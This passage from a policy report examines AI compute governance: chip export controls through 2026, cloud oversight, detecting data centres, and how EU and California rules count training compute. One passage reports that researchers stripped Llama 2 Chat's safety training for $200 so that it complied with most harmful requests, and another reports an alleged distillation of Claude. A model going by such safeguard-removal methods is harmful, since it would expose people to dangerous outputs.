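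In July 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that publishing papers on cryptography could break the laws on arms exports. He gave only his home address, but he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) records that the agency's director, Bobby Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress research, and that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own. Meyer's letter was about work by Martin Hellman's group at Stanford and did not mention RSA. The group presented its papers that October, with Hellman speaking for his students on a lawyer's advice, and nobody prosecuted them. One blog, *The Wonderful World of Bob and Alice* (2023), says the trouble delayed posting of the RSA memo until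 December.

Inman then sought a law to restrict cryptographic research, but Congress was not interested. He settled for a voluntary system in which researchers sent papers to the NSA before publication. By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 and found a security problem in two. The system lasted about a decade.

Sastry and colleagues simplify when they say that the government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA. It made a half-hearted attempt to restrict the whole field, with doubtful legal powers, and the constitutional protection of free speech had as much to do with the outcome as the ease of copying. But the episode shows how hard an idea is to contain. The NSA had reviewed and approved the grant application behind Rivest's work because the wording was too general to reveal what the work would produce. Researchers at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had invented the same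 method earlier in the 1970s and kept it secret, but academics reinvented it independently.

The government had more success with products. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, write that export controls did a great deal to limit the use of strong encryption, both abroad and in the United States. Computer companies made more than half their sales abroad and didn't want to build two versions of each product, so many sold the weaker, exportable version at home too. A 1992 deal gave quick export approval to software whose keys had at most 40 bits, which a personal computer could crack in about a month. The controls stayed tight until January 2000. They did much less to stop Pretty Good Privacy, an email encryption program by Philip Zimmermann. MIT's press published its source code as a book, in type that a computer could scan, and the government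 did not challenge it.

A government can slow the spread of something copyable while a few companies sell it and have a lot to lose, because it can put pressure on them. Once the thing is public, there is no seller to pressure. Similarly, a company that runs its AI model on its own servers can refuse customers, but it loses that control if it publishes the weights.

### Gatekeepers for chips

Most users of advanced AI chips rent time on them rather than own them, so cloud providers control much of the access to them. Providers already know which chips a customer is renting, for how long and how they are connected, because they need this information for billing. Governments can also require providers to identify their customers, much as banks must. The 2023 executive order proposed this requirement for foreigners renting enough compute to train a model with 10^26 operations.

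Such a rule would require very few customers to identify themselves, and the cost of renting 10^26 operations is too high for a university department or small firm to fall under it by accident. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that renting that much compute would cost at least $100 million, but their own inputs imply a higher figure. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of the time, performs up to 990 trillion operations per second. At 30% of that speed, 10^26 operations take about 94 million chip-hours, which would cost about $520 million at their price of $5.60 an hour.

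*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring or restricting hardware by how close they are to working. It rates collecting billing records as deployable now and identifying customers as near-term. Both methods are limited because each cloud provider sees only what its own customers do on its machines. It can't see what they rent elsewhere, or anything about companies that own their chips. For those companies, a government has to act when the chips are sold.

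### Export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips above a performance threshold. In October 2023 the Commerce Department added a limit on performance density, so that many small chips could not replace one restricted chip (Mondaq, *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment*, 2023). The department measures a chip's "total processing performance", which is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 (990 × 16). The 2023 rules control any chip that scores 4,800 or more.

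By late 2026, exporters needed licences to send such chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Biden administration had announced a much wider system in January 2025, with exemptions for certain allies and small orders, but the Trump administration never enforced it. Nvidia called the system "unprecedented and misguided", as Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported.

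These rules had a large gap. A Chinese company couldn't buy the chips, but it could rent them from a data centre in another country, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes. For four years, the controls mainly kept Chinese companies from owning chips, even though a company can train a model on chips it doesn't own.

The Commerce Department moved to close the gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit applies to the combined total from linked data centres. It also covers companies that train models on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For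 Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the exporter is presumed to know that it will exceed the limit. Chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 30% of peak speed, those chips would need about 14 years to perform 10^26 operations, 17 months for 10^25, and a little over seven weeks for 10^24. The limit thus stops a Chinese company from renting enough chips under the exemption for a very large training run, but leaves ample compute for small models and fine-tuning.

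The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the department believes that chips sent there are more likely to reach restricted buyers. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if they report regularly. The new licence requirements are evidence that some chips reached restricted buyers under the older controls, but they don't show how many.

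It is too early to measure the new rule's effect, because data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The effect of the earlier controls is also hard to measure. Chinese models still trail the best American ones, and people on both sides of the argument cite the gap, but its size depends on many things besides export controls. Chinese developers have used chips they bought before the rules, chips they rented abroad and chips made in China. They have also improved their methods and learned from American models. A narrow gap could mean that the controls failed to keep compute from them, or that they used less compute more efficiently. Telling these explanations apart would require an estimate of how much compute the same companies would have had without the controls.

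Exclusion also gives its targets a reason to find other suppliers. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying chips to China strengthens its incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. If China succeeded, the United States could no longer exclude Chinese developers.

### What outsiders can see

An activity is detectable if outsiders can notice it from its physical traces, and large-scale computing leaves many. A server with eight H100s draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced in 2023 needs more than 25 megawatts for its servers, as much as tens of thousands of American homes use, plus more for networking, storage and cooling. The building can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and its owner has to apply for permits and a grid connection. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that only about 140 data centres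 with a capacity above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. The largest AI sites built since then are far bigger.

The executive order's reporting threshold for clusters, 10^20 operations per second, corresponds to about 101,000 H100s drawing nearly 130 megawatts. A site of that size would be difficult to hide from a government with satellites. Infrared images can reveal its heat even if the owner has declared nothing, as Ansari notes. An AI supercomputer could be built underground, although Sastry and colleagues knew of none that had been. Governments can also require data centres to report their hardware. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

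Power use indicates the size of a cluster better than the size of a training run, because a developer can perform the same number of operations with fewer chips by running them for longer. At 30% of peak speed, 20,000 H100s would need about six and a half months to perform 10^26 operations. About 10,700 could do it in a year, drawing less than 14 megawatts. More efficient chips would reduce the power further, and spreading training over many sites would reduce the power drawn at each one. Competition discourages developers from waiting, since a model that takes an extra six months may be out of date by the time it is finished, but this would matter less to a state that cared more about secrecy than speed.

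Training older models left tiny traces. BLOOM, an openly released language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or 0.6% of what the servers in Amazon's cluster draw.

Finding a data centre also doesn't answer most of a regulator's questions. An outsider can't tell from the building or the electricity bill whether the chips are training a language model or simulating the climate, who the customer is, how many operations a training run has used, or what the resulting model can do. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as AI training.

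The operator can see more, including network traffic, power draw and memory use. Heim and colleagues explain that clusters serving users need constant internet traffic, while training clusters usually read data stored on site. Researchers have trained classifiers on such signals, and the best identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though nobody in those tests was trying to disguise their work. Even a 5% error rate produces many false alarms when AI training is rare. If 10 of 1,000 jobs are AI training and the classifier is wrong about 5% of each kind, it would flag 9 or 10 of the real ones and about 50 others. A flag would therefore be enough reason to question someone, but not to punish them.

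### Copies of the trained model

Excludability and detectability are properties of the hardware, and they don't extend to the trained model, which is a file that can be copied with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to make. Sastry and colleagues compare chips to uranium enrichment facilities but explain where the comparison fails. A state that gets a bomb design still has to obtain enriched uranium, which is the hard part, while someone who gets a model's weights already has what the chips were needed to produce.

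Model weights can leave a developer's control through theft, by hackers or employees, or because the developer chooses to publish them. The safeguards trained into the model then offer little protection. In 2023 researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had released. They used one graphics processor and $200, far less than Meta had spent on safety testing. The altered model complied with the vast majority of harmful requests they tried.

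Hardware controls do little to limit these copies. If one copy of a frontier model needs a few dozen chips, the 750 H100s that a Chinese company may rent under the new American rule could run about twenty copies. A compute threshold is also weak here, because it places duties on the company that trained the model and not on a person who downloads or steals the weights. Both weaknesses are reasons to act before a model's release, while its developer still has the only copy.

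A competitor can also benefit from a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic claims that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models. The two companies are competitors, and outsiders can't inspect the records behind the claim. If the claim is accurate, MiniMax's usage was large for a customer, though the exchanges would make a small training set. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, which is a guess, they would total 13 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 3 8B.

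Training on so little text adds hardly anything to a model's compute total, although the text may contain much of what the stronger model's developer paid to learn. The student still needs its own pre-training and usually falls short of its teacher. But its training compute will understate its capabilities, because another company did part of the work. The teacher's developer can try to exclude the copier by checking customers' identities and closing suspicious accounts, but it can't stop selling answers altogether, and any answer it sells can become training data.

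The American export controls announced in January 2025 covered the weights of advanced models as well as chips, but the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That control was the only provision written specifically for models. The new rule also extends the hardware controls to rented chips overseas.

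## Quantifiability: how a training run is counted

A compute threshold applies to the total number of operations that went into a model. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but nothing directly records this total, so developers estimate it from either the model's design or the chips that trained it. For a conventional model, the two estimates agree fairly well. Deciding which operations to count is harder, and different choices can put the same model above or below a threshold.

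### Two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B

The first method starts from the design. For every token of training text, a chip performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make the model's prediction. This is the forward pass. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

for a model with N parameters and D training tokens.

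Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a good test because Meta published so much about it. As the company explains in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it chose a standard "dense" design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

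That is almost four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American states' threshold.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to others in the same passage. Attention takes more compute as passages get longer. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, uses a more detailed calculation and gives a total of 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% higher than the formula's result. The correction is small because Meta used passages of about 8,000 tokens for most of the training and much longer ones for only about 5% of it. A developer that trained mainly on very long passages would need the fuller calculation.

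The second method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Meta reported 30.84 million hours of H100 use for this model. According to NVIDIA, an H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format Meta used. Running at that speed throughout, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations. No training run gets close to that speed, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Meta reported utilisation of about 40% in the main phase of training, which reduces the total to 4.4 × 10^25.

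That is about 16% above the first estimate. Attention accounts for roughly half of the gap. The rest probably comes from hours in which the chips ran below 40% utilisation, perhaps in the long-passage phase or in post-training. An average of 37% over all the hours would account for it. Chip failures contributed little. They occurred about every three hours during Llama 3's training, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that they reduced utilisation by only 1%.

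The hardware method depends on accurate inputs. Someone who mistakenly used the H100's 8-bit speed would get 8.8 × 10^25 for Llama, close to the American threshold. Utilisation is also hard to know from outside, though for language models it usually lies between 20% and 60%. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and the number format could therefore place Llama between 2.2 and 6.6 × 10^25. Although wide, this range lies entirely above the European threshold and below the American one.

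Epoch AI's database has 23 models whose developers published enough for both calculations, and the two results differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures and that the regulator use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. The annex to their study recommends the harmonic mean instead, though for Llama either mean gives 4.1 × 10^25. They prefer the hardware estimate if a regulator wants only one figure, since it works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. But it can't separate operations that count under a law from others run on the same chips.

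### From a cluster to a model

The hardware formula also gives the time a cluster needs to train a model of a given size. At full use, a cluster at Executive Order 14110's reporting level of 10^20 operations per second reaches 10^26 operations in

10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

At Meta's 40% utilization, a cluster at the order's reporting level would take about 29 days to train a model to the order's compute threshold. It could repeat Llama's training in 11 days and pass the European threshold in three. The order therefore required reports from owners who could train a model above its threshold in about a month.

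### Estimating the total before training

A developer can estimate the total compute in advance because it chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, and because companies plan before committing thousands of chips for months. According to Erben and colleagues, the estimate improves as training approaches. Three to 12 months ahead, while planning its infrastructure, the developer has only an approximate model size and an upper limit on its compute. One to three months ahead, it has a design and a rough amount of data. In the weeks before training, it settles most of the remaining choices with small test runs, and it commits the chips between a few days and two weeks before the start. Erben and colleagues recommend that the developer notify the regulator at this last stage, when the estimate is reliable but most of the compute has yet to be used.

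The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) follow similar reasoning. A provider should estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run and, if it expects to pass 10^25 operations, notify the Commission within two weeks. A provider with a lower estimate must keep tracking the total, because its later work on the same model adds to it. A model that took 8 × 10^24 operations by the time of its release would cross the threshold after a little over 2 × 10^24 more.

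The Commission accepts any method that a provider judges accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used almost 1.2 × 10^25 and crossed the threshold without knowing it.

Advance estimates also depend on training having an end. Some developers may come to update one model continually, without ever settling on a final total. For such cases, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify the regulator when they commit to a training regime they expect to cross the threshold within a set period.

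### Checking a reported total

A regulator's easiest check is to compare the two estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a discrepancy of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This is a loose test for methods that normally agree within a factor of two. Under their averaging rule, a developer could bring a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations below the European threshold by reporting one figure honestly and cutting the other to 6 × 10^24. The two figures would differ by a factor of only 2.5.

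The regulator could also calculate a third estimate from the developer's reported electricity use. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce its requests for information with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But all three estimates would rely on the developer's own records, so they wouldn't expose a developer that falsified those records consistently.

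Cloud providers are a more independent source. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) uses the term "compute accounting" for measuring the size of a customer's workload, as opposed to its type. A provider can use its billing records to calculate the most computation a customer could have done, which is an upper limit on the size of any training run it hosted. It can also measure how fast the customer is computing. A customer might start a training run with one provider and finish it with another, staying below the reporting threshold at each, but both could notice that it was computing fast enough to reach the threshold.

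This check has gaps. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so European regulators would need help from other governments or laws that reach beyond Europe. If a company trains on its own chips, regulators have no outside provider to question, and a provider with close ties to the company can offer little independent confirmation.

Regulators could also look for models that do much better on benchmarks than their reported compute would suggest. But if McCandlish's disclosure about the 2026 Claude models is accurate, this check would cast suspicion on honest developers with good methods. Whistleblowers could expose a false report, and EU law already protects them from retaliation. Researchers have proposed chips that log their own work for inspectors, but Erben and colleagues note that the technology is not yet available.

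A regulator can probably establish the order of magnitude of a declared run's compute, but it can't yet confirm the total to within the 30% margin that the Commission's guidelines set for providers.

### Which operations count

The EU threshold applies to the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training. Under recital 111, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, this amount includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines derive a general rule from this passage: providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

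California's rule is much shorter, but it counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and any other material modification of the model, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

Erben and colleagues propose that a developer count an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

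| Case | European Commission | SB 53 | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only some parameters active | Count the operations performed | Same, on a plain reading | Count active parameters only |
| Lower-precision arithmetic | Count all operations equally | Covers integer and floating-point operations; no adjustment for precision | Count equally, with a possible discount for near-binary models |
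| Synthetic data | Count the generation of non-public data, including discarded samples | Not mentioned | Leave out generation if other developers could reuse the data |
| Discarded experiments | Leave out | Not mentioned | Leave out |
| Fine-tuning another company's model | The modifier usually becomes the provider above a third of the original compute | Adds modifications to the original run | Add to the original total |
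| Reinforcement learning | Count, but leave out training of separate reward models | Count; no rule on the model's practice attempts | Count the updates and the attempts |

### Active parameters and number formats

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the model's specialised parts. If 60 billion of a model's 400 billion parameters are active for each token, training takes about 15% of the operations that a dense model of the same size would need. All three approaches give the lower figure, because the chips never perform the other operations.

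Erben and colleagues and the Commission count compute differently when a developer builds a model by combining existing ones. Suppose a developer combines ten models that each took 10^25 operations to train. By default, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, for a total of 10^25, although they admit that a developer could exploit this to hide compute. The Commission includes the compute behind all the weights that a provider combines, so its total would be 10^26.

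Number formats complicate the count less. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so halving the precision saves a developer chip time without lowering the count. Erben and colleagues support counting the common formats equally because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well in 8-bit and 16-bit. The format matters more for a cluster threshold, because an owner needs only about half as many H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

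Erben and colleagues are less convincing on extreme cases. They suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for BitNet models, which replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. But they get this figure by comparing how much energy the operations use, while a threshold counts operations. For a model with Llama's size and data, the change would reduce the total from 3.8 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^24. The Commission's guidelines contain no such adjustment.

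### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. This takes compute at three points: training the model that writes the text, running it to produce the text, and training the new model on the result. Both the Commission and Erben and colleagues count the compute used to train the new model and leave out the compute used to train the writing model. They disagree about how to treat the compute used to run the writing model.

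The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model generates 100 samples and the provider keeps the best 10, the provider must count the compute for all 100. Generating the data can take more compute than training on it. Each generated token takes about two operations per active parameter of the generating model. If that model is the same size as the new one and the provider keeps one token in ten, each token kept takes about 20 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to train on.

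Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data because a synthetic dataset, like text written by people, can be used to train many models. That compute can also be impossible to trace. UltraFeedback, a dataset for teaching models which answers people prefer, was made using 17 models, and the companies behind many of them have never disclosed their compute. Counting it would also treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it. These are good practical arguments, but, as the study acknowledges, they fit poorly with recital 111, which names synthetic data generation.

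Distillation raises the same problem. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. The Commission excludes the teacher's training from the student's total even if the same company trained both, so a developer can train a very large model, keep it in-house and release a capable student with a much lower total.

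### Discarded runs and other companies' models

Developers run many experiments that contribute nothing directly to the released model. The Commission excludes these experiments when their only benefit is what people learned from them, and it also excludes tests such as red-teaming. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) instead proposes that developers count all the compute a project used, except the compute behind existing open resources and compute used only to reduce risks to society.

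Counting all compute would remove the incentive to label useful training as an experiment. It would also include the large share of companies' R&D compute that never goes into a released model, and a wasteful developer would cross the threshold sooner without having a better model. The exception for safety work is hard to apply, and Erben and colleagues advise against such exceptions because the same technique often makes a model both safer and more capable.

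Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original total, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. A relative cutoff makes sense because changing a larger model takes more compute, but it has an odd result for Llama 3.1 405B, where the cutoff is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 operations to modify Llama and normally have no duties as a provider, although training a new model with the same amount would put that model over the European threshold.

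California's vetoed SB 1047 had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53 dropped that threshold and adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run. Read literally, this rule could make a lightly fine-tuned copy of a frontier model count as another frontier model, though it would not necessarily make the company that fine-tuned it a frontier developer.

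### Reinforcement learning

In pre-training, the text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training material. It attempts a problem many times, a person or program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful ones more likely. Each token of an attempt takes a forward pass, just as it would if a user had asked the question. If a model with N active parameters generates G tokens and the developer trains it on T of them, the stage takes about

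C ≈ 2 × N × G + 6 × N × T

When the developer trains on a quarter of the tokens, running the model accounts for 57% of the operations. In games the share can be far higher. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues calculate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only parameter updates would leave out more than 99% of that compute.

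They would count the self-play, because the games depended on the program's ability at the time and would have been much less useful for training another program. The Commission's guidelines don't mention practice attempts, but their general rule and their rule on discarded synthetic data both appear to cover them. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning but doesn't state whether that covers generating the attempts. A developer could argue that generating them is inference, which the statute doesn't mention.

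Whether to count post-training compute hardly mattered until recently. Meta used relatively simple post-training for Llama, and Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning the 405B model took about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, or 1% of pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, post-training took about 20% of the compute. Heim and Koessler proposed leaving post-training out of the count, partly to spare developers a new measurement after each round of fine-tuning. A year later, Heim co-authored the Erben study, which counts both pre-training and post-training.

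Measurement is also difficult. The formula requires a record of every token the model generated, including those from failed attempts. Chip-hours include this work automatically, but if a chip runs two programs at once, its logs can't show how much of the chip's compute each one used.

### One model under five rules

Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts model with 60 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer trains it on 2.5 trillion of them. Another in-house model, with 200 billion active parameters, generated 5 trillion tokens of text for pre-training. Failed experiments used another 6 × 10^24 operations.

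| Component | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × (60 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning: updates | 6 × (60 × 10^9) × (2.5 × 10^12) | 0.9 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning: attempts | 2 × (60 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Writing synthetic data | 2 × (200 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Failed experiments | Assumed | 6.0 × 10^24 |

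Whether the model is above the EU's threshold depends on which rows the developer adds up:

| Counting rule | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, as Heim and Koessler proposed | 7.2 × 10^24 | No |
| All parameter updates | 8.1 × 10^24 | No |
| Erben and colleagues | 9.3 × 10^24 | No |
| European Commission | 1.13 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Whole project, as in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* | 1.73 × 10^25 | Yes |

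Even under the Commission's rules, the result could still vary. Read literally, the rules would reduce the total to 9.3 × 10^24 if the developer published its synthetic data, even though the model would be unchanged. An honest estimate of 8.7 × 10^24 would also be within the permitted 30% of the true figure.

The same problem arises at California's threshold of 10^26 operations if every number in the example is ten times larger. SB 53 covers pre-training and reinforcement learning, which come to 9.3 × 10^25 operations if the attempts count. The model is therefore a "frontier model" only if generating the synthetic data is part of the training run, which the definition doesn't specify.

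The highest of the five totals is 2.4 times the lowest, which makes no difference to a model far from the threshold. Erben and colleagues accept rough counts because regulators set compute thresholds by orders of magnitude. But a developer that expects to land slightly above the threshold can choose the lowest of several defensible counts, or move some of its training into a category that the rules leave out.

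## Concentration of chip supply and of frontier training runs

A regulator can settle borderline compute counts case by case as long as only a few companies train models near the threshold. Proponents of compute governance assume that few do, but they tend to merge this assumption with a separate one that few companies make advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues put both in one chart of the supply chain, which runs from the single maker of the most advanced lithography machines to the "tens of organizations" that develop frontier AI.

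The two don't have to go together. One factory could supply thousands of developers, and a dozen chipmakers could sell mostly to one. Between the factories and the developers are the companies that own the chips and rent them out. Each of these concentrations helps a different kind of rule:

| What is concentrated | Who accounts for most of it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | ASML, TSMC and a few chip designers | Withholding chips, because a government can interrupt supply at a few points |
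| Chip ownership and rental | Five American companies | Withholding rented compute and identifying customers; it also helps a regulator check declared totals |
| The largest training runs | A small group of AI developers | A compute threshold, because the law then places duties on few companies |

### Chip production

ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture chips for companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips but has no chip factories of its own. Developing EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars, so a country that loses access to them can't quickly build replacements.

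Sastry and colleagues reported in early 2024 that TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips (the "10 nanometre" generation or newer) in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. They put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at over 90%.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips now provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Nvidia's share is lower than in the older figure partly because that figure counted only graphics processors, which excluded Google's and Amazon's chips.

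But the newer designers have become large suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google gets about three quarters of its compute from its own chips, called TPUs. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped computing power equivalent to two million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*). It has also begun shipping OpenAI's first chip. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, claims that the latest TPU performs at least as well as Nvidia's newest product (CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*), though he has a commercial interest in saying so.

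A government that wants to withhold chips therefore has to deal with more designers than it did in 2024. The factories are still a bottleneck, since TSMC makes chips for Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia.

Sastry and colleagues also called the supply of chips inelastic, meaning hard to increase quickly. This described the barriers to new chipmakers better than it described the output of existing ones. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. A few companies still control production, but they now make enough chips for many more customers to train large models.

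China is the main place where an alternative chip supply could develop. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei recently overtook Nvidia as the country's largest source of AI computing power, at least when measured by the chips' rated speeds. This is partly because official Nvidia exports to China had paused after the United States tightened its controls. Chinese companies still owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Smuggling may be substantial, since trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia, but Epoch doubts that it amounts to the millions of chips needed to close the gap with American companies.

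Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so China's 5% share is about a million. At 40% of peak speed, about 29,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, a typical length for a frontier training run. China's stock would be enough for more than 30 such runs at once if its owners pooled their chips and used them for nothing else. Concentrated production has helped the United States stay far ahead in total compute, but it can't guarantee that no Chinese company trains a model above a given threshold.

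### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, so a government could learn a good deal about where new chips were going by questioning a handful of buyers.

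Many of these chips serve other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. Google and Meta do own enormous numbers of chips, but their AI laboratories have to share them with cloud customers, advertising systems and other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute each of five developers used for research, training and inference, whoever owned it:

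| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimates for DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide up their chips. OpenAI, by contrast, has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because newer chips do more work per watt, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew even more over those two years, about 17-fold. The H100-equivalent is only an approximate unit because, as Epoch points out, it compares chips by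 their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic and ignores differences in memory and software.

Even OpenAI used only about 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The range comes mostly from uncertainty about how long data centres take to install chips. If they take three months, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running, and OpenAI used 11% of that compute. If they take six months, the total was about 12 million and OpenAI used 15%.

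The article concluded in May that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The September estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the larger total and 51% of the smaller one, so the conclusion holds unless installation is slow. The rest goes to recommendation systems, smaller language model developers, and models for images, robotics and biology, among other things.

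The concentration of chip ownership and use makes it easier for a government to control rented compute. A rule for a few cloud companies would affect OpenAI and Anthropic, which can't train a frontier model without them. It would affect Google and Meta much less, because they can train on their own chips.

The use of compute may become more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15 to 20% of the world's working compute. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch offers this as a naive illustration and doubts that such growth can continue for long.

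None of this would necessarily keep the number of developers above a threshold small, because a threshold is a fixed amount of compute, not a share of the world's supply. SpaceXAI, the smallest user in the table, has about 21 times the 29,000 H100s needed to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. A company with a twentieth of SpaceXAI's compute could also cross the threshold if it used nearly all of it on one model. As the world's supply grows, that company could still cross the threshold even if its share of the supply shrank to almost nothing.

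### How many models are above the thresholds

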